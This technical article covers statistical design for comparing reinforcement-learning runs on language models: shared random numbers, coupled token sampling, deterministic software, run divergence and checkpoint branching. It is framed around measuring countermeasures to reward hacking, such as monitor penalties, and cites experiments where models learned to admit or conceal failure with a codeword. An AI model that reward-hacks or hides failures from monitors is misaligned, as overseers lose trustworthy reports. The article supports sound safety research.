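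In language-model training, events often change order, and a higher random number doesn't consistently help or hurt. In token sampling, a high number may select a good word in one sentence and a bad one in the next. An early success may also help one recipe and harm another. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a positive correlation here, so the correlation has to be measured.

Sharing random numbers can increase variance even in much simpler systems, as Wright and Ramsay (1979) found with a typical model of stock control in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*. They also found that giving each random input its own stream usually worked best.

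In reinforcement learning, the idea appears in PEGASUS, a method Ng and Jordan published in 2000. It fixes a simulator's random numbers in advance, so that every candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) faces the same random draws. *Using Common Random Numbers for Simulation-based Planning with Rollouts* (Yadav, Maliakkal and colleagues, 2026) cites PEGASUS as one of the origins of variance reduction in the field, and proves that sharing all the random numbers can be counterproductive.

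In their counterexample, a simulated agent lands in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, policy 1 earns 2 points and policy 2 earns 4. In the second, policy 1 earns 3 and policy 2 earns 2. If each policy's state is drawn independently, the difference between their scores has variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. If both policies get the same state, the difference is either −2 or +1, which has variance 2.25. Sharing the draw makes the comparison noisier because the two scores are negatively correlated.

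Yadav and colleagues also found a way to share random numbers that never increases the variance. It applies to planning, where a program tries different first moves in simulation and then follows one fixed policy to the end. The program uses independent random numbers while the candidates can differ and shared ones afterwards, with keys built from the state, action, time step and simulation number. The proof requires the candidates to behave identically after that point, which two separately trained language models generally don't.

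In a simulated pension fund with 101 possible payouts to compare each year, full sharing did better than the safer scheme, which kept the first step independent. Yadav and colleagues consider reversals like the one in their counterexample uncommon in practice, because a state that is good for one policy is typically good for another.

### Sharing the luck of token sampling

For two models to share randomness when they generate text, the software has to turn the same random numbers into tokens in a way that makes the models more likely to pick the same ones. The simplest method, the *inverse transform*, lists the possible tokens in a fixed order, gives each one an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number U.

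Suppose the control model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the treatment model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If U is 0.45, the control picks A and the treatment picks B. The models pick the same token 80% of the time when they share U, compared with 35% when they use independent numbers. They agree less often than they could because changing the probability of A also moves the boundaries of B, even though B's probability is the same in both models.

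The *Gumbel-max* method draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token still comes up with exactly its intended probability. In the example, two models that share these random numbers agree about 87% of the time, close to the 90% maximum for any method. The choice switches from one token to another only if the second has become more probable relative to the first.

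*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses Gumbel-max to compare finished models. If one model gets a question with two possible answers right 60% of the time and another gets it right 50% of the time, the difference between their scores on one attempt has variance 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 under independent sampling. With shared noise, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so the difference is 1 on 10% of attempts and 0 on the rest, and its variance is 0.09.

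The savings were smaller on real tests. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions in computer science. With shared noise, the comparison was just as accurate with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was as much as 75% for more similar models. For very different models, the correlation was close to zero and there was no gain.

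A team can use this method when it tests the two arms of a training experiment, because models trained from the same starting point have the same vocabulary. It takes no extra computing time, but it reduces only evaluation noise.

Sharing noise doesn't change the average difference between two models' scores, but it can change how often one model beats the other. In the two-answer example, the better model wins 30% of independent comparisons and loses 20%, whereas with shared noise it wins 10% and never loses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that such changes can reverse a ranking of three or more models, no matter how many samples one collects.

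Responses during training may run to hundreds of tokens, so even a small chance of disagreement at each token adds up. If two models agree on each token with probability 0.999, they have about a 61% chance of writing the same 500 tokens. At 0.99, the chance is below 1%. After the first disagreement, the models are continuing different texts. The random number for position 41 may then help choose a digit in one response and a bracket in the other, so it no longer has the same effect in both runs. An extra word in one response also breaks the match, because it shifts the rest of the sentence to positions with different random numbers.

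Sharing a seed may still matter for a rare hack. If two nearly identical models each have a 1-in-200 chance of starting a response with the same trick, shared noise makes them likely to try it in the same response, so both arms could discover it at the same step. This is most plausible early in training. Before the first update, the arms have the same weights, and a countermeasure that acts only on rewards does not yet change what the model writes. If the arithmetic is also identical, the first batch of responses will be the same in both arms.

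### What exact repeatability takes

Making the arithmetic identical requires controlling the whole training system. Hu and colleagues list the five levels at which verl's deterministic mode works, and their settings.

| Level | What can vary by default | What the deterministic mode does |
|---|---|---|
| Training calculations | The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers | Chooses routines with a fixed order where they exist, and seeds all the generators |
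| Program settings | Values that Python, the programming language, computes differently each time it starts | Fixes them before the program starts and passes them to every process |
| Text generation | The effect of other requests in the same batch | Uses calculations that do not depend on the batch, and resets the generator for each request |
| Scheduling and routing | The order of requests and the server that handles each one | Gives each request a fixed priority and settles ties between servers by a fixed rule |
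| Reward model | The mix of requests that the grading model processes together | Processes one request at a time |

All five are necessary for two runs to match bit for bit. Even with all five, the runs may differ, because some operations have no deterministic version and verl only issues a warning when a run uses one of these operations.

The mode typically reduces the amount of training done per hour by 10% to 30% without a reward model. With a reward model, the reduction can be much larger because it handles requests one at a time. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode for debugging, checking that new code hasn't changed the results, and research comparisons, but not for routine training.

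SGLang, a program that generates text from trained models, also ran slower in its deterministic mode, by 34% on average when LMSYS tested it in 2025. Combined with slime, another training library, it produced identical curves in two GRPO runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. According to slime's *Reproducibility* guide, this requires deterministic options in both the text generator and the training program, and three settings that control communication and arithmetic on the graphics processors.

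These modes depend on the hardware arrangement staying the same. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the same competition mathematics questions to an 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed seed. They tested 12 arrangements, combining three batch sizes with splitting the model across one, two, four or eight processors. On average, the model gave 12 different responses to each question. Using calculations that do not depend on the batch size reduced this to about eight. All 12 arrangements gave the same text only when the researchers also fixed the order of additions across processors, and responses then took 22% to 63% longer than normal. A faster precaution for a paired experiment is to run both arms on the same type and number of processors.

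A related line of work makes two programs within one run agree. Many systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *IsoExec* (Jiang) removed nearly all of this mismatch, but each step took 25% longer, and there was no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps. Agreement between the two programs does not by itself make two runs repeatable, because requests can still arrive in a different order or use different random numbers.

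Exact repeatability is harder still for agents that take several turns and use tools. Hu and colleagues state that verl does not support it. Verl's multi-turn program gives each attempt a random identifier and no fixed priority, though developers could change that. A harder problem to fix is that outside tools take a different amount of time on each run, so requests reach the text generator in an unpredictable order. Keying each random draw by sample instead of by server would remove one way that order affects the text. It would not help if the tools returned different results, as a live web search might.

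Determinism is worth using in a paired comparison if it raises the seed-level correlation enough to offset the slowdown. If throughput falls by 30%, the computing time for ten pairs of runs is enough for only seven. Starting from a correlation of zero, determinism would have to raise it to 0.3 to recover the lost precision, or to 0.1 if throughput falls by 10%. Keyed random streams cause no comparable slowdown, since generating random numbers takes very little time compared with running the model. A team could use them throughout and turn on the deterministic mode only for a few steps at the start, to check that two control runs match and that the treatment with its effect disabled matches them.

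## How quickly runs with the same seed drift apart

Two runs of the same recipe can match bit for bit if the software makes the arithmetic deterministic and fixes every random draw. A treatment run and its control match only until the treatment first changes an update. If the treatment is a countermeasure that penalises responses flagged by a monitor, both runs compute identical updates until the first flag. The penalty then changes one run's update, so the two models assign slightly different probabilities to every token and eventually write different responses to the same prompt. In Wong and colleagues' environment, a hack with a 1-in-200 chance would usually trigger the monitor within the first two steps. A false alarm could separate the runs even sooner.

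The value of the pair then depends on how much training amplifies the difference between the arms. If the difference stays small, the arms still share most of their random variation, but if it grows, they can end up as far apart as two runs with different seeds. Researchers have studied this by making a tiny change to one of two otherwise identical runs.

### A change in the last digit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to classify small photographs. They trained it again with every source of chance fixed, but changed a single weight before training by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two runs' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both runs finished at about 90% accuracy.

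Over 100 runs that differed only by a one-bit change, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when every source of chance varied. For a small language model, the standard deviation of perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 0.19 with the one-bit changes and 0.18 with everything varied. In linear models, a one-bit change altered none of the test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

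In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how the effect of a change depends on when it happens. They trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, perturbed one copy, and continued training both with the same data and training noise. At the end, they measured the *loss barrier*, how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A barrier means the copies have settled in separate valleys of the loss surface.

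At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to create a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a perturbation had to be very large, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, to have any effect. Raising the learning rate more slowly and using larger batches also made training more stable. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so no fixed doubling time can predict how long a pair will stay similar.

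Starting from a model with a long training history may not keep reinforcement learning runs on a language model from drifting apart. Pre-trained image models were far more stable than new ones, but when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems.

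Runs that settle in the same valley can still end with different results. Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the randomness differ between runs. The final accuracies were nearly as spread out as before. Their runs received new noise at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed each copy once.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter language model by about one part in 100,000 at various points in a 5,000-step pre-training run. They then trained the perturbed and unperturbed copies on the same batches for another 200 steps. The distance between the two copies' updates was 96% of the length of the unperturbed copy's update for a perturbation at step 2,000, and 4% for one at step 4,000.

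They describe the steps at 0.96 as nearly independent, which overstates the divergence. Two unrelated updates of equal length would differ by about 1.41 times their length, and copies that received their batches in different orders reached about 1.43. At 0.96, two updates of equal length have a cosine of 0.54, so they point in broadly similar directions. Sharing the data evidently kept the updates partly alike.

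Across ten checkpoints of this run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the final separation, so large steps seem to account for much of the sensitivity. A larger model, OLMo-1B, was more stable. After 1,000 further steps, its perturbed and unperturbed copies predicted a different most likely next token only 2.3% of the time.

### Similar scores, different answers

The average scores of these models barely showed the drift. After the perturbation at step 2,000, Liu and colleagues' two copies gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions on a test of physical common sense, yet both scored 56.0%. Across larger tests, they gave different answers to 16.2% of questions. The copies disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7% of the time, and fewer than 1% of their longer texts were identical. Their validation losses differed by at most 0.06, while the loss fell from 5.48 to 3.92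 over the run.

Many predictions are nearly tied, so a small change in the weights can reverse them without much effect on the loss. Gains on some questions also cancel declines on others.

Two runs can have such close averages simply because every run of the recipe scores about the same, whatever its seed, so close averages don't show that pairing works well for average scores. Two of the image classifiers with one-bit changes disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost exactly as often as two classifiers with different seeds (10.7%), although all of them had an accuracy of about 90%.

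For reward hacking, individual behaviours matter more than average reward, because two models can earn the same reward while only one of them cheats.

### When the model writes its own training data

In Kwok and Liu's perturbation experiments, both copies kept learning from the same examples. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee that, because the model's actions produce the examples. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone called the resulting feedback between actions and updates a *cascading effect* in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

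Nagarajan and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Breakout with deterministic software, so that five runs had identical scores throughout. They then let one source of chance vary at a time, with five runs for each. When only the rounding on the graphics processor varied, the agents had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps, because the differences were too small to change an action. By the end, after 20 million steps, the standard deviation of their scores was 12.4% of the mean. When only the starting weights varied, it was 43.6%. Five runs are too few to rank most of the sources, but the difference in variance between these two was significant at the 10% level. In slides about the work, the researchers listed combining paired tests with deterministic software as a question for future research.

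Feng and colleagues did a similar experiment with a language model. A graphics processor may not have enough memory for all 32 responses in a training step, so the software can process them in smaller groups and add up the results. The researchers changed only the size of these groups and kept the seed, the order of the puzzles and the total of 32 responses fixed. All six versions compute mathematically the same update, but they round differently.

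| Responses processed at once | Solve rate at step 300 | Disclosure rate at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.463 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.836 |
| 8 | 0.412 | 0.787 |
| 16 | 0.365 | 0.848 |
| 32 | 0.327 | 0.644 |

One of these models admitted failure on fewer than a fifth of the puzzles it got wrong, and another on more than four fifths. Five repeats of one version matched bit for bit, even on different machines of the same type, so ordinary irreproducibility cannot explain the gap. In a single-step test from identical weights, regrouping changed the update by 1.9% of its length. The first set of responses was identical across groupings, and the runs diverged after that.

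Moving a run to another type of GPU changed its responses from the first step. The final disclosure rate was 0.204 instead of 0.787, while the solve rate was similar. For a 14-billion-parameter model, disclosure rates ranged from 0.125 to 0.933 across four arrangements, though these differed in hardware as well as grouping.

The solve rates of the six runs with the same seed have a standard deviation of 0.052, compared with 0.047 for the 20 runs with different seeds. For disclosure rates, the standard deviations are 0.255 and 0.185. Keeping the seed fixed did not visibly bring the runs closer together, even though the only disturbance was rounding, which is much smaller than the disturbance from a real countermeasure.

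### Why the simulated economy behaved differently

Sharma's simulated economy had seed-level correlations mostly above 0.9, even though adding a basic income is a far bigger change than a rounding error. The two results are compatible if one divides the variation between runs into two parts. Let V₁ be the variance that comes from luck the arms share, and V₂ the variance from luck that differs between them. For two runs of the same recipe, the correlation is then

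ρ = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂).

Two runs can differ in every detail and still have highly correlated outcomes if their shared randomness has already determined the factor that most affects those outcomes. Sharma offers this kind of explanation, in which the seed largely determines the tax regime and the basic income adjusts the policy within it.

His seeds also determined the networks' starting weights. In most reinforcement learning on language models, every run starts from the same pre-trained weights, so different seeds cannot create lasting differences through the starting weights unless training adds adapters. Runs with the same seed stop sharing token sampling in any useful sense once their texts differ, but they share the prompt order to the end. Liu and colleagues' batch-order result suggests that this keeps their updates more alike, but it does not show that their final outcomes will be correlated.

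The correlation also depends on the horizon, the number of steps between the start of the treatment and the measurement. Among Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, the standard deviation of disclosure was about 0.06 up to step 45, 0.10 at step 90, 0.14 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300. The variance at step 45 was therefore about a tenth of the variance at step 300. If paired runs shared all their randomness for the first 45 steps and none afterwards, and the early differences lasted unchanged, the correlation at step 300 would be only about 0.1. It could be higher if training amplified the early differences in a consistent direction, but the runs' unstable ranking is evidence against that.

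Outcomes of the same runs can also differ in how much they vary across seeds. The Greek reasoning model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied widely in accuracy across three seeds, but all three versions always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Pairing helps little with outcomes this stable, because there is little variation between seeds to cancel. Disclosure, by contrast, varies greatly across seeds.

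A hacking rate could fall anywhere between these cases. A shared seed could matter a great deal if early luck determines whether a run ever discovers the hack, but it will matter much less if every run discovers the hack and later luck determines how far it spreads.

### Measuring what a shared seed buys

An experimenter can measure how much luck survives by comparing A/A pairs that share a seed with runs that do not:

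1. Run the control recipe twice with the same seed and check that the results match exactly. If they don't, uncontrolled noise is already separating the runs.
2. Choose a disturbance that should make no difference, such as a new group size or a one-bit change to one weight. Check that the weights still differ a few steps later, because low-precision arithmetic can round a tiny change away.
3. For each of several seeds, train one run with the disturbance and one without.
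4. Square the difference between the two outcomes at each seed, halve it, and average over seeds. This gives the same-seed variance. The halving is necessary because the difference between two runs contains the luck of both.
5. Calculate the variance of the undisturbed runs across seeds.
6. Divide the same-seed variance by the variance across seeds, and subtract the result from 1. This is the A/A correlation.

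If the team saves checkpoints, it can repeat the calculation at each one without further training and see how far into training the effect of the shared seed lasts.

A version that takes less compute puts all the disturbed runs on a single seed and assumes that seed is typical. Summers and Dinneen used this version, as did Feng and colleagues, and their published spreads imply the following correlations.

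| Training task | Outcome | SD with one seed and a trivial disturbance | SD with everything varied | Implied A/A correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Loss | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy (points) | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.42 |
| Small photographs | Accuracy (points) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Small photographs | Loss | 0.0068 | 0.0072 | 0.11 |
| Small language model | Perplexity | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0 |
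| Reinforcement learning on Countdown | Solve rate | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on Countdown | Disclosure rate | 0.255 | 0.185 | 0 |

The formula gives negative numbers for the last three rows, but the table shows zero because an A/A correlation cannot be negative. The supervised rows come from 100 runs per condition. The reinforcement learning rows have only six disturbed runs, and if outcomes are normally distributed, their 95% intervals for the correlation extend up to about 0.63 for the solve rate and 0.43 for disclosure.

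A low A/A correlation is informative about treatments too. Let f(S) be the control's expected outcome given the shared luck S, and g(S) the treatment's. If the rest of the luck is independent between the arms, the covariance between their outcomes is the covariance of f(S) and g(S), which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The variance of f(S) is the control's A/A correlation, ρ_C, times the control's total variance, and the same holds for the treatment with its own A/A correlation, ρ_T. It follows that

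|ρ| ≤ √(ρ_C ρ_T).

If the control's A/A correlation is 0.3, the correlation between the arms cannot exceed 0.55, even if the treatment's A/A correlation is 1. That is below the break-even value of 0.58 for three pairs, so a team can rule out pairing at that scale without training any treatment runs. A high A/A correlation would mean only that pairing might help.

Estimating the correlation precisely takes many runs. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of estimates from ten A/A pairs would fall between roughly −0.6 and 0.6. With 20 pairs, or 40 runs, the range is still about ±0.4. That is too many runs for a single comparison, so the measurement makes most sense for a team that will reuse one training setup many times, or that can study a smaller model first and accept the risk that the larger one behaves differently.

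### Correlations in language-model training

Papers on reinforcement learning for language models rarely, if ever, report the seed-level correlation ρ between two recipes. Some report the spread of the paired differences and the spread of each recipe's results, which are enough to calculate it.

The highest correlations come from *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which trains models with GRPO and VEPO on the same three seeds and averages their scores over six mathematics benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.46 for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO. This implies a correlation of about 0.98 between the two methods' scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation is about 0.8.

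With only three pairs, the sample correlation would be 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, and 0.8 or more about 20% of the time, even if the true correlation were zero. A third recipe on the same seeds gives some support for a real correlation, since its deficit relative to VEPO at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. But the comparison hardly needed pairing. The 2.2-point advantage is so large relative to the spread that an unpaired test with three runs per arm would also have detected it.

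Feng and colleagues' matched runs are more informative because there are 20 pairs. The treatment was an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied to failed responses. With the anchor's strength set to zero, the modified software reproduced the original weights byte for byte in every available check, so the arms differed only in the treatment.

The anchor lowered the solve rate by 0.060, with a 97.5% interval from 0.031 to 0.089. If this is an ordinary t-interval, the 20 paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.053. The two arms had standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.029, so with independent seeds the differences would have had a standard deviation of 0.056. This implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between paired runs, even though the runs were exactly repeatable.

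The same calculation works for a second version of the anchor, which applied to every response. Its runs had a correlation of about 0.3 with the unanchored runs (95% range roughly −0.1 to 0.7) and about 0.6 with the runs that used the first version (roughly 0.2 to 0.8). The higher correlation between the two anchored arms is plausible, because they received similar treatments and the anchor itself restrains drift. All three correlations are uncertain, and the 95% range for the first version and the unanchored runs was roughly −0.4 to 0.5.

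The evidence for disclosure is less direct. In three further experiments, Feng and colleagues exempted the sentence that admits failure from the training penalty for a failed response, and compared matched pairs with and without this exemption. They report intervals for the average change, but not the spread of each arm. If both arms varied as much as in the main experiments, the implied correlations are about −0.3 (15 pairs) and 0.3 (20 pairs) on Countdown, and 0.2 (20 pairs) on the shortest-path task.

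At a correlation of 0.1, pairing helps very little. It reduced the variance of the difference between anchored and unanchored runs by about 9%, and the larger t-multiplier for 20 pairs cancels most of that reduction. None of these experiments measured a hacking rate, so a team testing a countermeasure on a new model has no published correlation to rely on and should plan for as many runs as independent seeds would need.

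## Branching both arms from one checkpoint

Paired runs may diverge within the first few steps, and checkpoint branching postpones this. A team trains one run with the control recipe, saves it partway as the *parent checkpoint*, and continues it several times, switching on the change in some of these *branches*. All the branches share the effects of chance from before the save, including any early difference that training has already amplified.

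Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used an early form of this design to study image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random image alterations. They then measured the barrier between the two final sets of weights, this time as a rise in error. For ResNet-20, a small classifier, the rise stayed below two percentage points if they made the copies at least 3% of the way through training. For ResNet-50, a larger network, they had to make the copies at least 20% of the way through.

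Copies made later in training also have less time to separate. To rule this out as the explanation, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, training every copy for the full number of steps after the split, regardless of when they made it. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

Their copies used the same training recipe with different random numbers, whereas a treatment comparison changes the recipe between copies and keeps the random numbers the same as far as possible.

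### The procedure

1. Train the parent with the control recipe up to the branch point, and save its full training state, which is everything that determines the next update.
2. Restore that state separately for the treatment arm and the control arm.
3. Choose a branch seed. Derive the random streams of both arms from it, and keep the order of the prompts the same.
4. Switch on the change in the treatment arm and alter nothing else.
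5. Train both arms for the same number of steps, and give both the same test.
6. Go back to the parent checkpoint and repeat with a new branch seed.

The last step sets a new seed because the restored random generators would otherwise repeat the same draws, and with deterministic software every control branch would be an exact copy of the first. With several parents, each parent also needs its own branch seeds. If all the parents shared one list of seeds, the first pair from every parent would train on the same batches, and the pairs would not be independent. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, computes each seed from the identity of the checkpoint and the number of the repeat.

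### What a branch has to restore

The weights are only part of the training state. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey the other things that carry information from one step to the next. For reinforcement learning on a language model, the list looks like this:

| Part of the training state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapters | The branch continues a different model |
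| Optimizer memory (running averages of past gradients) | The first updates have the wrong size |
| Step counter and learning-rate schedule | The learning rate jumps, often back to its value at the start of training |
| Random generators | The branch may reuse the draws from the parent's first steps |
| Position in the data | The branch trains again on prompts that the parent has already used |
| Reference policy (a frozen model that a penalty uses for comparison) | The penalty may hold the branch close to the wrong model |
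| Replay buffer (stored responses that the algorithm uses again) | The branch learns from new responses only, until the buffer refills |
| Unfinished rollouts (responses that the model is still writing) | The branch loses mostly long responses, since these are the likeliest to be unfinished |
| Other running values, such as average rewards or the current difficulty level | The branch scales rewards or chooses prompts differently from the parent |

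The data position matters even in a short run. One of Feng and colleagues' runs has used 600 puzzles by step 150. A branch that restarted the data from the beginning would spend its remaining 150 steps on the same 600 puzzles.

A missing reference policy can change the treatment. Feng and colleagues' anchor penalizes the current model for differing from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning. For each token, the penalty is proportional to eʳ − r − 1, where r is the logarithm of the frozen model's probability minus the logarithm of the current model's, so it is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the software made the frozen copy from the parent checkpoint instead, the penalty would start at zero and then pull the branch towards the model at step 150 rather than the original model.

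A replay buffer takes time to refill. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis estimate how long an item stays in a queue by dividing the queue's length by the number of items that enter at each step. A buffer of 3,200 responses that gains 32 per step would take 100 steps to fill, which is most of a 150-step branch.

### Why optimizer memory matters most in practice

Optimizer memory is the part most likely to be missing from a checkpoint, because it is so large. Most language-model training uses a version of the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model in 16-bit numbers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 112 gigabytes instead of 16. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) describes machines with so little power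 or bandwidth that saving only the weights is the realistic choice.

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times a ratio, which is the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. When a weight's gradients are mostly noise, positive and negative ones cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the ratio is typically about 0.23 in magnitude with the usual settings. Just after these averages are reset, each contains a single gradient, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and the first update moves the weight more than four times as far as usual. *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes and noisy updates when training resumes after such a reset.

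The averages recover at different speeds. With the common decay settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the influence of an old gradient halves in about 7 steps for the first average and about 690 for the second. A 150-step branch would end long before the second average had recovered.

A reset can also improve results, which makes it easy to mistake for a successful treatment. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), clearing Adam's averages at intervals improved agents' performance on a set of 12 games, and clearing only the second average was also quite effective. If a team lets the parent run continue as the control but restarts the treatment from a file that contains only weights, the measured difference will include the effect of the reset. The procedure therefore restores both arms from the checkpoint.

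Resetting the optimizer in both arms removes that bias but may still change the estimated effect. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tests an edit that rewrites a language model's weights without changing what the model computes. The researchers cloned one checkpoint into several branches and trained each for 2,500 steps. When they reset the optimizer in both arms, the edit worsened perplexity by 0.277, and perplexity was worse with the edit in all seven paired seeds. When both arms kept their optimizer memory, converted to fit the edited weights in the treatment arm, the edit worsened perplexity by only 0.058, almost five times less. The reset branches also restarted their learning-rate schedule, so the optimizer memory may not explain the whole gap.

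Some training systems now routinely restore the full state. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that manages reinforcement learning runs and restarts them from checkpoints to make certain changes. A restart restores the model, the optimizer, the trainer, the rollout state and the step counter, along with the random state and data position where these are available. If the change replaces the training data, the system also checks which data the new run is using, since a saved position in the old data may not apply to the new data. The system records the parent of each resumed run.

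### Checking that the arms start equal

Truong requires two checks before measuring anything. The first is to run a control branch twice with the same seed and compare the results bit for bit at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. The weights, optimizer state and raw model outputs must all match. Equal accuracy is not enough, because two models that have already diverged can have the same rounded score.

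The second check is that no branch shares memory with the checkpoint it came from. Loading a saved state sometimes creates only a reference to the stored numbers instead of a copy. Training the first branch then overwrites the checkpoint, so the second branch starts from a model that has already had extra training. Truong's software tests every array in the model and the optimizer for this fault.

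A branch can also run with the wrong settings. Truong's parent runs used two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. His branches read the strength from the restored optimizer, because a shared configuration file could have given some of them the wrong value.

Feng and colleagues made similar checks on language models. Their software stops if the optimizer memory is missing, and they confirmed that a branch gives identical results when repeated on a separate machine.

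Two branches can match each other and still both be wrong, for example if neither restored the parent's optimizer state. To detect such errors, a team can restore the parent with its original random streams, train it for a few steps, and compare the result with the parent's uninterrupted run. A mismatch means that the checkpoint is incomplete or the arithmetic isn't deterministic. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also recommend logging a short fingerprint of the data order and of each buffer, so that others can verify what a branch inherited.

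### The saving in computing

Branching saves the steps that the arms would otherwise repeat. With P parents, n pairs, a branch point at step k and a final step T, the total is

Pk + 2n(T − k),

compared with 2nT for separate runs. These are the totals for five pairs that end at step 300:

| Design | Steps before branching | Steps after branching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate runs | – | – | 3,000 |
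| One parent, branched at step 150 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| Five parents, branched at step 150 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| One parent, branched at step 240 | 240 | 600 | 840 |
| Five parents, branched at step 240 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |

If each pair has a new parent, branching can save at most half of the steps, because each pair still needs at least the steps of one full run. Using a single parent for all pairs takes fewer steps, but the result then describes the effect only from that starting point. A team that already has suitable checkpoints from earlier runs needs to run only the branches.

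A later branch point gives the treatment less time to act. A countermeasure that takes 200 steps to show its effect will look useless in a 60-step branch, however precise the measurement.

### How much luck is left after the branch point

Let V₁ be the variance in the outcome from randomness before the branch point, and V₂ the variance from randomness after it. The difference between two independent runs has variance 2(V₁ + V₂). Two branches from one checkpoint share the randomness before the branch point, so their difference has variance 2V₂ if the size of the treatment effect doesn't depend on the checkpoint. Using the same seed for both branches may reduce the variance further.

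Feng and colleagues measured the later part directly. They restored four parent runs at steps 150 and 240, and continued each run ten times from each point to step 300. The ten continuations had the same data order and differed only in the random draws used to sample the model's responses. Two of the parents had learned to admit failure, and the other two had learned to write a neutral sentence, a *codeword*, instead. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of the learned behaviour in each set of ten.

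| Behaviour | Parent's seed | Branched at step 150 | Branched at step 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure disclosure | 123 | 0.56 to 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Failure disclosure | 124 | 0.11 to 0.88 | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Codeword | 123 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.86 |
| Codeword | 124 | 0.31 to 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.91 |

The standard deviations in the eight tests ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, with a median of 0.10. The standard deviation for disclosure across the 20 full runs of the main experiment was 0.185. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so at the median, branching needs about 3.4 times fewer runs. A comparison that takes 54 full runs per arm would take about 16 branches per arm.

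That is probably too optimistic, because a team that picks a checkpoint at random may get one with a much wider spread. The expected variance depends on the average of the eight variances, and the test with the widest spread dominates that average. Estimating each variance from the published ranges gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.146, which reduces the saving to a factor of about 1.6.

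The four disclosure tests are less encouraging still, with a typical standard deviation, estimated in the same way, of about 0.16. A set of 20 full runs with what appears to be the same wording of the admission had a standard deviation of 0.141, so branching did not reduce the variation in this comparison. On average over many parents, branches cannot vary more than full runs, so the excess must come from having only two parents, one of them unusually sensitive. Checkpoints differ in sensitivity, and two are too few to estimate the average.

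Feng and colleagues also used branching to test their anchor. They trained ten parents with the anchor to step 150, then continued each one four times with the anchor on and four times with it off. The anchor lowered the solve rate from 0.386 to 0.344 and had no detectable effect on average disclosure. The 40 branches without it had a standard deviation of 0.138 around their parents' averages, which would imply a saving of about 1.8 compared with the main experiment. The test took 13,500 steps, compared with 24,000 for 80 separate runs.

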